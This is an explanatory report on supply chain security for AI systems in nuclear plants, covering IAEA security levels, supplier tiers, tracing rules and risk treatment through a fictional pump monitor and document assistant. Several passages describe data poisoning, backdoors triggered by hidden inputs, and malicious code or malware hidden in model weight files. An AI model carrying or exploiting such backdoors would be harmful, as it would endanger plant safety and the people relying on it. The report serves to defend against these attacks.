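# Supply chain security for AI systems in safety-critical facilities

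## What makes up the supply chain of an AI system

The supply chain of an AI system consists of all the organisations, goods, data and services that contribute to the system before and during its use. Even a modest program that advises maintenance staff may depend on a sensor maker, a chip manufacturer, a software vendor, a cloud company and a few volunteers who maintain a free software library. Supply chain security means keeping attackers from using any of these to tamper with the system or spy on its user. It matters most in safety-critical facilities such as nuclear plants, waterworks, chemical plants and hospitals, where a wrong output can end in physical harm. The organisation that runs such a facility, its operator, is responsible for safety there, including the safety of parts that outsiders made and that the operator often cannot inspect.

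In this field, safety means protection against accidents and failures, while security means protection against deliberate acts. One bad part can raise both concerns, as Case Lackner and Zarka (2025) point out for counterfeits in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*. A fake component may break because it is poorly made, or an attacker may have planted it to gain access to the plant's computers. Testing a sample of parts catches poor workmanship fairly well, but an attacker can design a part to pass the test.

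Nuclear plants have the most detailed procurement guidance, and they are adopting AI quickly. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report that the operators of nearly all 94 US reactors received an offer to bring AI into their operations during 2026, and that most accepted.

### Two example systems

Two fictional systems at one nuclear plant serve as running examples. The pump monitor reads vibration and temperature from the plant's cooling-water pumps and alerts maintenance staff when a pump seems to be wearing out, but it does not control any equipment. The document assistant is a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, and it uses the plant's procedures and drawings to answer staff questions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grades plant computer systems by security level, from 1 (most stringent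 protection) to 5 (least stringent). For illustration, the pump monitor is assigned level 3 and the document assistant level 4, with added confidentiality requirements because of the drawings.

The pump monitor belongs to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries write in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that predictive models are typically found on the OT side and language models on the business network, where they sometimes work with data exported from OT.

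The pump monitor and the document assistant carry different risks. CISA and its partners describe a fictional purchase much like the pump monitor, a model meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the risk they name is that staff replace equipment too early. For a cooling-water pump, a missed fault seems more serious. The document assistant could give a technician the wrong version of a procedure. It could also leak sensitive information, and the agencies warn that network diagrams, schematics and safety-related information remain useful to attackers for a long time.

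### From raw data to daily use

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training sets the weights. To train the pump monitor's model, software feeds it a stretch of past vibration readings, compares its prediction with what happened to the pump, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model can assess readings that were not in its training data.

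Suppose the plant buys the pump monitor from a specialist vendor. The raw data come from a sensor and a transmitter at the pump, which turn vibration into a digital signal. The transmitter has its own supply chain. *A novel approach for analyzing the nuclear supply chain cyber-attack surface* (Eggers, 2020) estimates that more than a dozen organisations around the world might take part in designing, making, programming and testing one such device, which the paper counts as relatively simple. The transmitter also contains firmware, software stored in a hardware component that runs before or beneath the operating system. A plant database collects the readings, and technicians add repair records. The vendor combines all this with other plants' failure records, which this operator may never see.

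Next, the vendor's engineers train the model. They clean the data, write training code on top of free software libraries and rent processors from a cloud company. To save time, they may start from a model somebody else has trained. When they are satisfied with the results, they write the model's weights and structure to a file and package it with the software needed to run it. The vendor delivers the package as a download or sends a preloaded server by courier, in which case a shipper, a warehouse and perhaps a customs office also handle it. An integrator, a contractor who assembles components into a working system, installs the package and connects it to the plant database.

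The supply chain continues after the system goes into use. The vendor sends new versions, may log in remotely to diagnose a fault, and may ask for the plant's latest readings to retrain the model.

World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes NIVA, a real counterpart of the document assistant. NIVA, made by the California company Atomic Canyon, answers questions using regulatory and industry documents, and it searches them with a family of models named FERMI. According to World Nuclear News, the company trained FERMI with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer, using more than 53 million pages from the US nuclear regulator, and published it on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The chip maker Nvidia is among the company's investors. A plant that buys such a product therefore depends on a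 regulator's archive, a government laboratory, a public download site and a start-up with its own backers. The plant would still have to ask which language model writes the answers, since FERMI is used to find the relevant pages.

### Five classes of component

In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), cybersecurity agencies from eight countries sort these contributions into five classes: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The table applies these classes to the two examples.

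| Class | Pump monitor | Document assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Vibration and temperature readings, repair records, failure records from other plants | Text used to train the language model; the plant's own procedures and drawings |
| Models | Fault-prediction model | Language model that writes answers; smaller model that finds relevant pages |
| Software | Training libraries, database connector, operating system | Document reader, search index, program that runs the model, chat window |
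| Infrastructure and hardware | Sensors, transmitters, plant server, storage | Servers with graphics processors, their firmware and drivers, document storage |
| Third-party services | Rented computing for training, integrator, vendor's remote support | Model-sharing site, vendor updates, outside hosting if the model runs off site |

The agencies ask where the data come from and how the buyer knows that nobody has tampered with them. Data can also be unsuitable by accident, and a monitor trained on readings from the wrong type of pump will perform poorly. In data poisoning, someone deliberately changes training data to alter how the trained model behaves. Confidentiality is also a concern, because people who can query or take apart a model can sometimes recover parts of its training data.

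An attacker can also tamper with the finished model. They can alter the weights, for instance to add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. They can also leave the weights unchanged and insert ordinary malicious code into the file that contains them, so that the code runs when a user loads the model.

The remaining classes, software, hardware and third-party services, look more familiar. AI software tends to depend on many libraries, any of which can contain a flaw or malicious code. The agencies judge that most hardware risks mirror those of conventional systems, although specialised processors bring drivers and firmware that plant staff may not have managed before. Third-party services range from rented storage to having a supplier build and run the whole system. The agencies worry about suppliers' own poor security and about unclear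 responsibility, where customer and provider each assume that the other has put a protection in place.

### The supply chain attack surface

The IAEA's *Computer Security Approaches to Reduce Cyber Risks in the Nuclear Supply Chain* (2022) defines the "supply chain attack surface" as the set of touchpoints at which an adversary could compromise hardware, firmware, software or information about the system during supply chain activities. An inventory of components does not show these touchpoints, each of which is either an organisation in the chain or an exchange between two organisations. For the pump monitor, they include the vendor, the cloud company, the courier and the download link. *Deconstructing the Nuclear Supply Chain Cyber-Attack Surface* (Eggers and Rowland, 2020) describes the exchanges as often the weakest points, because a device then leaves one trustworthy environment and travels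 through an unsecured channel to the next.

A supplier's tier is its distance from the operator. Tier 1 suppliers sell to the operator, tier 2 suppliers sell to tier 1, and so on, though IAEA publications number the tiers in other ways. Operators usually know their first-tier suppliers far better than those further back.

The IAEA also distinguishes direct relationships, where a contract links two organisations, from indirect ones, which involve two groups. The first is bodies outside the line of supply, such as a regulator or an independent security assessor, which hold sensitive information about the plant and could lose it. The second is the suppliers of suppliers. In the IAEA's example, a plant contracts with a vendor to buy a data diode, a device that lets data flow in one direction only. The vendor's shipper and the developers of any open-source software inside the diode also affect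 the product, but the plant has no agreement with either.

The IAEA then lists six types of attack. Eggers and Rowland, who both contributed to the IAEA publication, had earlier matched each type to publicly known incidents:

- Theft of intellectual property, design or data. Attackers stole the private keys with which the hardware companies RealTek and JMicron signed their software. The keys served Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz.
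- Malicious substitution. In the ShadowHammer attack, someone replaced the computer maker Asus's update program with a copy that contained a backdoor. The copy could reach any customer, but the attackers wanted some 600 particular machines.
- Alteration of a design, specification or requirement. A random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the company RSA used in a security product, had a design weakness that left room for a backdoor. Programmers who followed the design faithfully built the weakness in.
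- Alteration of development, build or programming tools. A doctored version of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, circulated on third-party websites under the later name XcodeGhost. Developers who used it produced compromised apps.
- Malicious insertion. Attackers placed Stuxnet at five Iranian vendors of industrial control systems as a route to Natanz.
- Tampering or configuration manipulation. A consultant to the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in the United States connected a data line behind the company firewall. The SQL Slammer worm came in, spread to the plant network and made plant systems unavailable.

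The Davis-Besse case fits its heading only loosely. Eggers and Rowland say the worm targeted a class of database servers in general, so it seems to have reached the plant incidentally, through a contractor's shortcut. The types also overlap. The IAEA uses SUNBURST, a backdoor that reached customers inside a library in a vendor's product, as an example of altered designs, but it could equally count as malicious insertion. The list is probably most useful as a set of prompts for operators, who can ask which of the six types an attacker could carry out at each touchpoint.

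Attackers can also combine types of attack. Eggers and Rowland describe a hypothetical case in which a thief takes a vendor's signing key, replaces an update with a malicious one and signs it. The malicious update then passes the plant's check of the digital signature, which is meant to prove cryptographically that the vendor approved the file. For the pump monitor, such an update might contain weights that make it miss one pattern of bearing wear.

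### What AI adds to ordinary procurement

In a conventional monitoring program, a programmer writes a rule, such as an alarm above a fixed vibration limit, and a reviewer can read it. The pump monitor's limit exists only as a pattern in the weights, learned from data, so anyone who changes the data can change the behaviour without touching the code. Case Lackner and Zarka note that the buyer may know only some of the training data, or none of it. It is harder to say how often attackers exploit this. NCSC-NZ and its partners report that adversaries already poison training data, but they describe no case at an industrial plant.

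Weights are also much harder to inspect than code. A customer with enough leverage can demand a conventional system's source code and pay someone to read it, although Case Lackner and Zarka concede that tracing every step of such a system is complicated too, and that customers often lack the information to try. With a trained model, even the developer may be unable to explain which connections it has learned. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but often without its training data, and the weights alone give little insight into how the model works. Attackers can also hide fragments of malware among the weights, where antivirus programs may not look for them.

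The demand for computing power also pushes work off site and brings in cloud companies that an ordinary plant system might not need. This pressure is strongest in training. A finished model can run on site. NEI Magazine reports that the Diablo Canyon plant in California installed Atomic Canyon's earlier product on its premises, using Nvidia equipment, to index more than two billion pages while keeping the data isolated. But on-site installation barely widens the choice of suppliers. Case Lackner and Zarka put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 70 to 90 percent at the end of 2024, and they expect systems developed in-house to rely on the same few makers of chips and underlying models.

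Plant data can also flow outward through the same chain. A temperature reading is normally of little interest after a few hours. CISA and its partners warn that if a vendor trains a model on it, a trace may persist in the model for much longer and reveal how the plant operates. They add that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. An operator who replaces a controller can therefore acquire an AI supply chain without having decided to buy AI.

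Most attack routes, however, are old. The NCSC-NZ guidance still warns about attackers who publish a malicious library under a name that resembles a popular one, which works against any software project. The IAEA observes that what customers call supply chain attacks usually turn out to have begun with a network intrusion, physical access or an infected portable device at a supplier. None of the six incidents above involved an AI model. An attacker who wants to blind the pump monitor may find it easier to alter the transmitter's firmware than to poison a training set, and a plant without AI is also exposed to the firmware attack.

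## Grading the application and deciding how many supplier tiers to trace

An operator cannot investigate every organisation behind an AI system with equal care, so it first grades the application by how much harm the system could do in its particular job, then decides how far back to trace the supply chain. The grade depends more on the job than on the technology. For example, a vibration model that monitors a workshop fan needs less protection than the same model monitoring a pump that helps cool a reactor.

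A system can cause harm by giving wrong output, by stopping or by leaking information, which security specialists call losses of integrity, availability and confidentiality. The IAEA's supply chain publication ranks an alteration that nobody notices as the worst result of an attack on a plant function. Strange behaviour that staff can see ranks lower, and outright failure lower still. By this ranking, a blank screen on the pump monitor is a smaller problem than a screen that wrongly shows healthy pumps. But if the monitor only sends a message when it detects wear, staff cannot tell a crashed monitor from a healthy pump unless the monitor also sends a regular signal to confirm that it is running.

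### The IAEA security levels

The five security levels come from the IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021). Plant staff list the plant's functions, such as shutting down the reactor or controlling access to a building, and give each function a level. A system then takes the level of the function it performs. If it performs several, the most demanding one counts. An annex offers these criteria for a nuclear power plant:

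| Level | What a compromise could cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Radiological consequences for people off the site | Reactor protection system |
| 2 | Weaker emergency management, physical protection, safety in normal operation or control of the main nuclear process | Operational control systems |
| 3 | No harm to safety or physical protection, but other major effects, for instance on power generation | Process supervision in the control room |
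| 4 | No short-term effect on plant performance, but a possible long-term one | Work permits, document management |
| 5 | No effect on safety, availability or performance | Office software |

The annex is only an example, so a plant or its regulator may set the boundaries between grades differently. The criteria also leave out the likelihood of an attack because, according to the IAEA's supply chain publication, too few attacks on nuclear security have become public to estimate it. The grade therefore depends almost entirely on the severity of the worst outcome. This is cautious, but it does not help the operator predict which supplier an attacker would choose.

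A less stringent level can be enough where people have another way to get the same information. The IAEA mentions analogue tools and human observation. For the pump monitor, a technician with a handheld vibration meter could justify a less stringent level, provided the technician still makes inspection rounds.

### Autonomy and place in the plant

In their joint paper of September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators consider the consequences of an AI system's failure together with its autonomy, meaning how much it may do without a human. Autonomy matters because a person has a chance to spot a wrong prediction if the system only displays it, but may not if the system acts on it.

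Case Lackner and Zarka note that the regulators' paper mentions security only briefly. Its approach still seems to apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker who controls an advisory system must also fool a person. How hard that is depends on the person's habits. If the plant cancels its manual vibration rounds because the monitor seems reliable, the monitor in effect determines which pumps nobody looks at, although it officially controls nothing. Case Lackner and Zarka therefore advise buyers to consider how an AI system could influence the people who use it.

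The guidance that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 sorts AI uses by their position in the plant's network. It uses the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into layers, from the physical equipment up to the business systems. Predictive models typically belong to levels 0 to 3, and language models to levels 4 and 5. The two example systems fit in as follows:

| Purdue level | What is there | Connection with the examples |
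|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Sensors that supply the pump monitor |
| 1 | Controllers that act on equipment | None at present; a trip command would arrive here |
| 2 | Local supervision and operator screens | Pump alerts, if operators see them on their screens |
| 3 | Site-wide operations, plant databases | Pump monitor's model and its data |
| 4 and 5 | Business network and outside connections | Document assistant |

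A Purdue level shows where a system sits in the plant's network. It cannot replace the security level, because the controllers for a car park barrier and a safety valve can both sit at Purdue level 1. It does help identify what else an attacker could reach from the system. The pump monitor at Purdue level 3 is closer to the controllers than the document assistant is, so a compromised monitor could be a better starting point for an attack on other equipment.

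### Grading the two examples

If the pump monitor only advises staff, it fits security level 3, where the IAEA's example criteria place digital equipment that assists operation or maintenance. A wrong output could lead to pump damage and lost power generation. If the monitor stopped reporting and staff noticed, they could return to manual rounds. A leak of old vibration readings would probably matter less. The IAEA observes that an attacker would gain more from a system's passwords, source code and other key information than from its process data. This assessment assumes that other instruments, or people, would detect a failing pump before it affected safety.

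The document assistant is harder to grade. If staff lost access to it, they could open the procedures themselves, and the IAEA lists document management as an example for level 4. But the annex criteria cover only integrity and availability, not confidentiality. In its main text, the publication ranks the disclosure of sensitive information as a high consequence, second only to outcomes such as sabotage with unacceptable radiological effects. It also reserves levels 1 to 3 for systems with an important role in safety or security, and a searchable collection of plant drawings might well qualify.

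A table in the IAEA's supply chain publication pairs level 4 with information classified as restricted, level 3 with confidential and level 2 with secret. The assistant can therefore stay at level 4 only if none of its drawings is classified above restricted. Otherwise the operator can raise the whole system to level 3 or leave the most sensitive drawings out of the index. Leaving them out is cheaper, and staff lose little if they rarely need those drawings.

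Suppose the vendor offers an upgrade that lets the pump monitor trip (automatically stop) a pump when the model predicts that a bearing is about to fail. This could save an expensive pump, but a false prediction can take away cooling, and an attacker no longer has to persuade a technician to stop the pump. According to the IAEA, systems that remove heat from the reactor core usually receive level 2. If the pumps serve that purpose, the monitor moves up from level 3 to level 2. It would belong at level 1 if the plant's analysis showed that a false trip could cause off-site radiological consequences. If the pumps serve only the turbine side, an operator might argue for keeping level 3.

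The higher grade changes the supply chain itself. At level 3, the IAEA's example requirements allow remote maintenance case by case, under strict control. At level 2, they forbid it and allow network data to flow only outwards to level 3, apart from acknowledgements and a few controlled signals. The vendor could no longer log in remotely to diagnose a fault, and someone would have to carry new weights into the plant on a storage device. The storage device would then replace the remote connection as a touchpoint to secure.

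The operator can avoid much of this by separating the two functions. The model keeps advising at level 3, and a conventional vibration switch with a fixed limit trips the pump. The IAEA describes a similar arrangement for reactor protection, in which a data diode separates the control room displays from the equipment that prevents accidents. Case Lackner and Zarka would probably favour the separation, since they hold that humans must keep decision-making authority over AI systems in nuclear facilities. The IAEA calls for a review of the risk assessment whenever a function or system changes, so a vendor's software update that adds a trip feature should trigger a new grading.

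### How far contracts should reach

Once the operator knows the level, it can decide how many tiers of suppliers to deal with. The IAEA ties this to the level in its supply chain publication. Systems at level 1 are likely to need formal contracts down to and including tier 5. At level 5, a click-through licence may be enough, which is the kind of agreement that appears on the screen during installation. For the levels between, the publication describes the demands in terms of impact:

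| Level | Impact | What the operator does about suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severe | Identifies all suppliers and controls them through direct, formal contracts |
| 2 | High | Extends formal contracts beyond tier 2, unless certification or similar assurance takes their place |
| 3 | Moderate | Decides whether to impose or confirm protective measures further down, for example at tiers 2 to 4 |
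| 4 | Limited | Applies general security requirements to its purchases |
| 5 | Negligible | Applies general requirements, or accepts the supplier's standard licence |

These rules are less binding than they may look, because the publication is not formal IAEA guidance and mostly describes what operators "could" or "typically" do. Its tiers also reflect a supplier's role as much as its distance from the plant in the supply chain. Tiers 1 and 2 are mainly integrators, and tiers 3 to 5 are manufacturers of equipment and its parts. Since a working plant often buys spare parts directly from a manufacturer, a company that the IAEA calls tier 3 may be the plant's direct supplier, which is tier 1 in the numbering used here. "Down to tier 5" is perhaps best understood as down to the manufacturers of the components within each part.

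The demand at level 1 is almost impossible for AI to meet. A model may depend on free software whose volunteer authors have signed no agreement, and on training data whose authors do not know the model exists. The IAEA also wants level 1 systems to be verifiable and testable against a potential attack, which is difficult when nobody can interpret the model's weights. A strict reading would keep most of today's AI models out of level 1, which may be sensible.

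Case Lackner and Zarka give more flexible advice for AI systems. They recommend establishing the security of the supply chain as many layers deep as feasible, given the sensitivity of the application, and cite the IAEA's graded approach in support. A supplier that refuses to answer questions makes deeper tracing infeasible, but it would be odd for the operator to demand less because of that refusal. For a sensitive application, the operator should treat the refusal as a reason to add a safeguard or look for another product.

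### Purchase type, bargaining power and complexity

What an operator can demand from suppliers depends on the type of purchase. The IAEA distinguishes catalogue, simple and complex purchases. In a catalogue purchase, the operator takes a standard product on the seller's terms and has to provide the protection itself. It normally deals only with tier 1, often without knowing who that supplier's own suppliers are. In a simple purchase, the supplier adapts an existing product. The operator can set a limited number of security requirements, and it deals with tiers 1 and 2 and perhaps 3. In a complex purchase, the operator specifies the requirements and may deal with every tier for the critical elements.

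A pump monitor that the vendor adapts to one plant's pumps is roughly a simple purchase, which suits level 3 fairly well. The document assistant and its server are more likely to come from a catalogue. The version of the monitor that trips pumps would require a complex purchase and would probably cost more.

A plant also has more room to make special security demands under a continuing contract than in a one-off order, because the supplier could lose future business. An operator that owns several plants can gain some bargaining power by combining their needs in one contract. Even so, a global processor maker is unlikely to let a customer inspect its factories if that customer buys only a few servers. The IAEA combines these factors in a procurement matrix, in which security requirements become stricter as purchases go from standard catalogue orders to complex contracts.

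The matrix can show that a plant lacks the leverage over its supplier that the grade requires, for example when a function needs level 2 but the product is available only from a catalogue. The plant can then pay for a customised product, build a safeguard around the standard one, or use the system for a less important function.

The IAEA suggests using a complexity matrix to estimate how much work a purchase needs. The buyer lists attributes of the supply chain, weights them by importance and scores them. The chain counts as not complex if the result is below 3.0, moderately complex from 3.0 to 3.5, and complex above 3.5.

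Suppose the plant scores the document assistant from 1 to 5 on four attributes. It gives 4 for the number of countries involved, 2 for custom work, 2 for outside access after delivery and 5 for unknown lower-tier suppliers. With weights of 20, 30, 20 and 30 percent, the weighted average is 3.3, or moderate. If the plant instead gives unknown suppliers half the weight and the other three attributes 15, 20 and 15 percent, the average rises to 3.8, or complex. The IAEA leaves the weights to the buyer's experience. The matrix is therefore useful for planning staff time and for comparing purchases under the same weights. It cannot prove that a chain is safe, and the average can hide one very bad score.

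### Why complete tracing fails

The number of suppliers to trace grows quickly with each tier. Suppose the operator has 8 direct suppliers for a system, each of these has 8 suppliers of its own, and so on for five tiers. Suppose also that each supplier has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being under an attacker's control. The chance that an attacker controls at least one of *N* suppliers is then 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*N*.

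| Tiers traced | Suppliers in the last tier | Suppliers in total | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 64 | 72 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 512 | 584 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 4,680 | 37% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 37,448 | 98% |

If checking one supplier took one working day, checking 37,448 would take one employee about 170 years. The fifth tier, where the plant has the least influence, accounts for seven-eighths of that work.

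The 98 percent figure cannot serve as a forecast, because both starting figures are invented and the calculation leaves out two facts. First, suppliers overlap, and many branches end at the same chip makers and software libraries. If the 37,448 places in the chain belonged to only 5,000 different organisations, the chance would fall to 39 percent, but one compromised library could then affect many components at once. Second, most compromises never reach the product. Data theft from a supplier's payroll system, for example, does not alter a pump monitor. If only one compromise in a hundred affected what the plant receives, the chance of such an event would be 3.7 percent, even with 37,448 separate suppliers.

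Attackers also choose their targets, so the risk is not equal or independent across suppliers. A company that writes firmware is a more useful target than one that makes screws. Data on actual rates are poor. Case Lackner and Zarka cite a 1990 US General Accounting Office report, according to which more than 60 percent of operating US nuclear plants had, or suspected they had, counterfeit or non-conforming parts. This suggests unsuitable parts got through nuclear procurement quite often, but it does not show how many came from someone who wanted to attack a plant.

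Even an operator with unlimited staff would struggle to map the full supply chain, because companies change suppliers, treat their sources as trade secrets, or do not know them. Case Lackner and Zarka doubt that anyone can do so precisely. They mention new commercial services that use AI to trace supply chains in depth, though as of April 2025 they knew of no extensive use in the nuclear sector. Such services may let operators trace much more of the chain, but they will not necessarily give operators a choice of supplier, because an apparent change of supplier can lead back to the same company a few tiers down.

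Tracing suppliers also creates a security risk. With each questionnaire, the plant discloses something about its equipment to another company, and the finished supplier map would interest an attacker. The IAEA warns that some security requirements are themselves sensitive and may need protection before the plant shares them with bidders.

### A rule for stopping

The operator needs a reason to stop that is better than running out of time. For a single supplier, a rough expression for the remaining risk is:

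risk = *p* × *r* × (1 − *d*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker compromises the supplier, and *r* is the chance that the compromise then reaches the plant's system or data. The plant's checks and safeguards detect or block the effect with probability *d*, and *C* is the harm if they fail.

Tracing another tier mainly helps the operator estimate *p*, which it can rarely measure and hardly influence. It has more control over the other terms, because it can keep sensitive data away from the supplier, test what arrives, or limit what the system may do. If these steps already make the risk acceptable, further tracing adds little. The IAEA similarly says that resources for protection are scarce and that operators should concentrate on the tiers where a compromise would pose an unacceptable risk.

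As a practical rule, the operator keeps tracing a branch of the supply chain as long as the supplier at that point could change the system's function or expose sensitive data unnoticed. The operator stops where an independent check or a plant safeguard covers what that supplier could do.

A check justifies stopping the trace only if it covers the change in question and takes place after the supplier's last opportunity to make that change. A factory test, for example, cannot detect tampering by a courier who handles the product later. The check must also be independent of the supplier, so a vendor's own test program is not enough to clear the vendor. The IAEA adds that strictly protected systems should not rely solely on less protected ones, so an alarm on the office network is a poor reason to stop tracing the suppliers of a level 2 system.

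A plant can refuse to install weights that it discovers have been altered, but it cannot undo a leak of its drawings. For confidentiality, tracing therefore continues down each branch of the supply chain until it reaches a supplier that never receives the sensitive data or cannot read them.

If the rule allowed the operator to drop six of every eight suppliers at each step, it would have to trace only 62 suppliers across five tiers instead of 37,448. The dropped suppliers still pose some risk, and the plant depends on its checks to contain that risk.

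### Applying the rule to the pump monitor

The transmitter at the pump could send false readings, but a technician who regularly measures the same pump with another manufacturer's meter would notice a lasting difference. Flow and pressure instruments that bypass the monitor provide further evidence. For an advisory system at level 3, the operator can therefore reasonably stop tracing at the transmitter's manufacturer, without continuing to the makers of its chips.

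The courier who delivers the server could replace its software. Checking the vendor's digital signature would reveal the replacement, so the operator need not study the courier's subcontractors. The check does not protect against a malicious or compromised vendor, or an attacker who has stolen the vendor's signing key, so the operator still needs to trace the vendor's branch of the supply chain.

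The failure records from other plants are more difficult because someone who altered them could train the model to ignore one pattern of bearing wear. A test on this plant's own past failures would show whether the model performs well in general, but it could miss a pattern that has never occurred there. The operator should therefore find out which plants supplied the records and who handled them on the way. It can stop tracing earlier if a fixed-limit vibration alarm, separate from the model, would catch the same wear in time. How much warning is needed depends on what the alarm must protect, since ten minutes may be enough to protect the reactor but not to save the pump.

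If the monitor is allowed to trip pumps, several of these reasons to stop tracing no longer hold. The manual measurement, taken perhaps once a month, is too infrequent to prevent a false trip, which takes seconds. The fixed-limit alarm warns of missed wear but doesn't prevent the monitor from stopping a healthy pump. The operator could resume tracing the branches for training data, software libraries and server firmware, or it could install an interlock, a simple hard-wired device that prevents the monitor from stopping more than one pump and lets a standby pump start whatever the monitor does. If losing one pump is tolerable, the interlock limits the harm from a false trip originating in any of those branches. It has suppliers of its own, but far fewer than the model does.

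### Applying the rule to the document assistant

Many suppliers could cause the document assistant to give a wrong answer, including the developers of the language model and the search software. The technician can protect against nearly all of these sources by opening the official procedure before starting work and following it instead of the assistant's summary. With this check in place, the operator has little reason to trace the language model's training data just to guard against wrong answers.

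Checking the assistant's answers against the official procedure works only if technicians do it, and a technician who has received a hundred correct answers may not open the procedure for the next one. The plant can make the check part of the work permit and have the assistant display the procedure's number and revision. If the plant finds that staff still skip the check, it no longer covers those branches of the supply chain, and the operator has to look further into the model's origin or restrict the assistant to less important questions.

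The confidentiality branches cover every company that could receive the drawings. If the assistant runs on a plant server with no outside connection, the developer of the language model never receives them, so that branch can end there. The maintenance company that replaces failed disks still needs to be traced, because a broken disk may contain readable data. If an outside company hosts the assistant, the operator has to trace the drawings to that company, its backup provider and any support staff with access. The IAEA notes that a customer and a supplier may value the same information differently. A hosting company that treats the drawings as ordinary business files may pass them to subcontractors without any additional protection.

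The operator may therefore trace one branch of a product's supply chain to tier 1 and another to tier 3. Tracing every branch to the same depth would waste effort on the language model and miss the disk repair company, although it would be simpler to write into a procedure.

### When deeper tracing is worthwhile

The rule works badly where checks are weak, and several checks on AI are weak. A tester who does not know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to find the backdoor. Case Lackner and Zarka concede that nobody can imagine and test every situation an AI system might meet. If a model performs an important function and the plant has no separate safeguard, a good test result is not enough reason to stop tracing at the vendor. The history of the model and its data may then be the best evidence available, even if incomplete.

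An example from outside the nuclear industry shows how much an ordinary check can miss. In 2024, pagers and walkie-talkies exploded in Lebanon, killing more than 30 people and injuring hundreds. Case Lackner and Zarka relay the claim that agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, hid explosives in devices that carried a legitimate company's logo and sold them to Hezbollah. The devices apparently worked as pagers, so the buyer would have learned little by testing their normal function. Asking who actually made them might have helped, although a capable intelligence service would have prepared answers.

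The operator also needs to trace some deeper tiers to confirm that a check is independent. Two vibration meters from different brands may contain the same sensor chip and firmware, so one compromise could make both wrong in the same way. The operator can discover this without a complete map by comparing the lower tiers of the monitored item with those of the instrument that checks it, and looking for names that appear in both. Component lists make the comparison much easier. The operator should expect overlap in chips and underlying models, because a few companies dominate those markets.

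The case for tracing more supplier tiers grows with the harm the application could cause. A weak check may be acceptable for an application graded level 4, where the possible harm is limited, but at level 2 it leaves a serious risk, so the operator has to trace further, strengthen the check or reduce what the system can do.

### Treating the risk that remains

When tracing stops, the operator still has to decide what to do about the risk it has found and the risk it has left unexamined. The IAEA lists four options:

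- **Modify the risk.** The plant adds or changes protective measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. Removing unneeded software from the monitor's server is one example, and the pump interlock is another.
- **Retain it.** The plant accepts the risk without further action. The IAEA permits this only if the risk already meets the plant's acceptance criteria. Its example is commercial software such as an operating system, which will always contain some unknown flaws even after the buyer has installed every update.
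- **Avoid it.** The plant gives up the activity that creates the risk. It could decline the trip feature, or keep secret drawings out of the document assistant. Disconnecting a system from all networks avoids remote attacks, but portable devices and the supply chain still offer a way in.
- **Share it.** Another party takes over part of the risk. The integrator may agree to manage its own suppliers, or an insurer may cover some of the cost.

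The application's grade limits how the plant can treat a supply chain risk. Where a compromise could have unacceptable consequences, such as a serious release of radiation, the IAEA allows the plant only to modify or avoid the risk. The type of purchase also limits the options. A catalogue seller will seldom take on the buyer's risk, so the plant has to add its own protection or retain the remaining risk.

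Operators can overestimate risk sharing more easily than any other option. The IAEA calls it critical for supply chains, since only the integrator has contracts with its own suppliers and can impose conditions on them. But the operator remains strictly liable for its own performance. The IAEA also reported in 2022 that insurers were starting to exclude cyber losses from general and nuclear policies, although cover for harm to the public from radiation was unaffected. It added that no policy can cover the loss of an operating licence or a criminal penalty. An operator that leaves tier 3 to its integrator therefore still needs evidence that the integrator has checked that tier.

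## Choosing between in-house, customised and commercial systems

How an operator acquires an AI system determines many of the checks the operator can carry out later. A plant that holds a model's weights can test those exact weights for as long as it uses them. If the plant instead rents access to a vendor's model, the vendor may replace the model a week after the plant tests it.

### Five ways to acquire AI

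An operator can buy a finished product, have a vendor adapt one, build on an open-weight model, train a model from scratch, or accept AI that comes built into other equipment.

| Option | What the operator sees and controls | What it can test | Skills it must keep | Suppliers that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Settings, user access, its own inputs; rarely the model or training data | Outputs of the version now in service | Procurement, security review, spot checks | The vendor and everyone behind it |
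| Product adapted by a vendor | Requirements, the plant data it supplies, often the timing of updates | Outputs on the plant's own cases | The same, plus engineers who can write requirements and judge results | Vendor, integrator, makers of the underlying model and chips |
| Own system on an open-weight model | Weights, version, location and surrounding software; seldom the original training data | The whole system, offline and repeatedly | AI engineering, software maintenance, security testing | Model developer, download site, library authors, chip maker |
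| Own model from scratch | All of that, plus training data and training code | The same, plus the effect of changing the data | All of these, plus data science | Library authors, chip maker, sensor makers, any rented computing |
| AI inside other equipment | Perhaps an off switch | The device as a whole | Enough knowledge to notice the AI and ask about it | Equipment maker and its suppliers, often unnamed |

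An "adapted" system may be one that the vendor has only connected to the plant's database, or one whose weights it has retrained on plant data. Retraining can leave traces of that data in the weights, so the operator should ask who keeps the new weights and whether other customers will receive them. If the vendor keeps them, the plant may have to repeat the retraining when it changes vendors.

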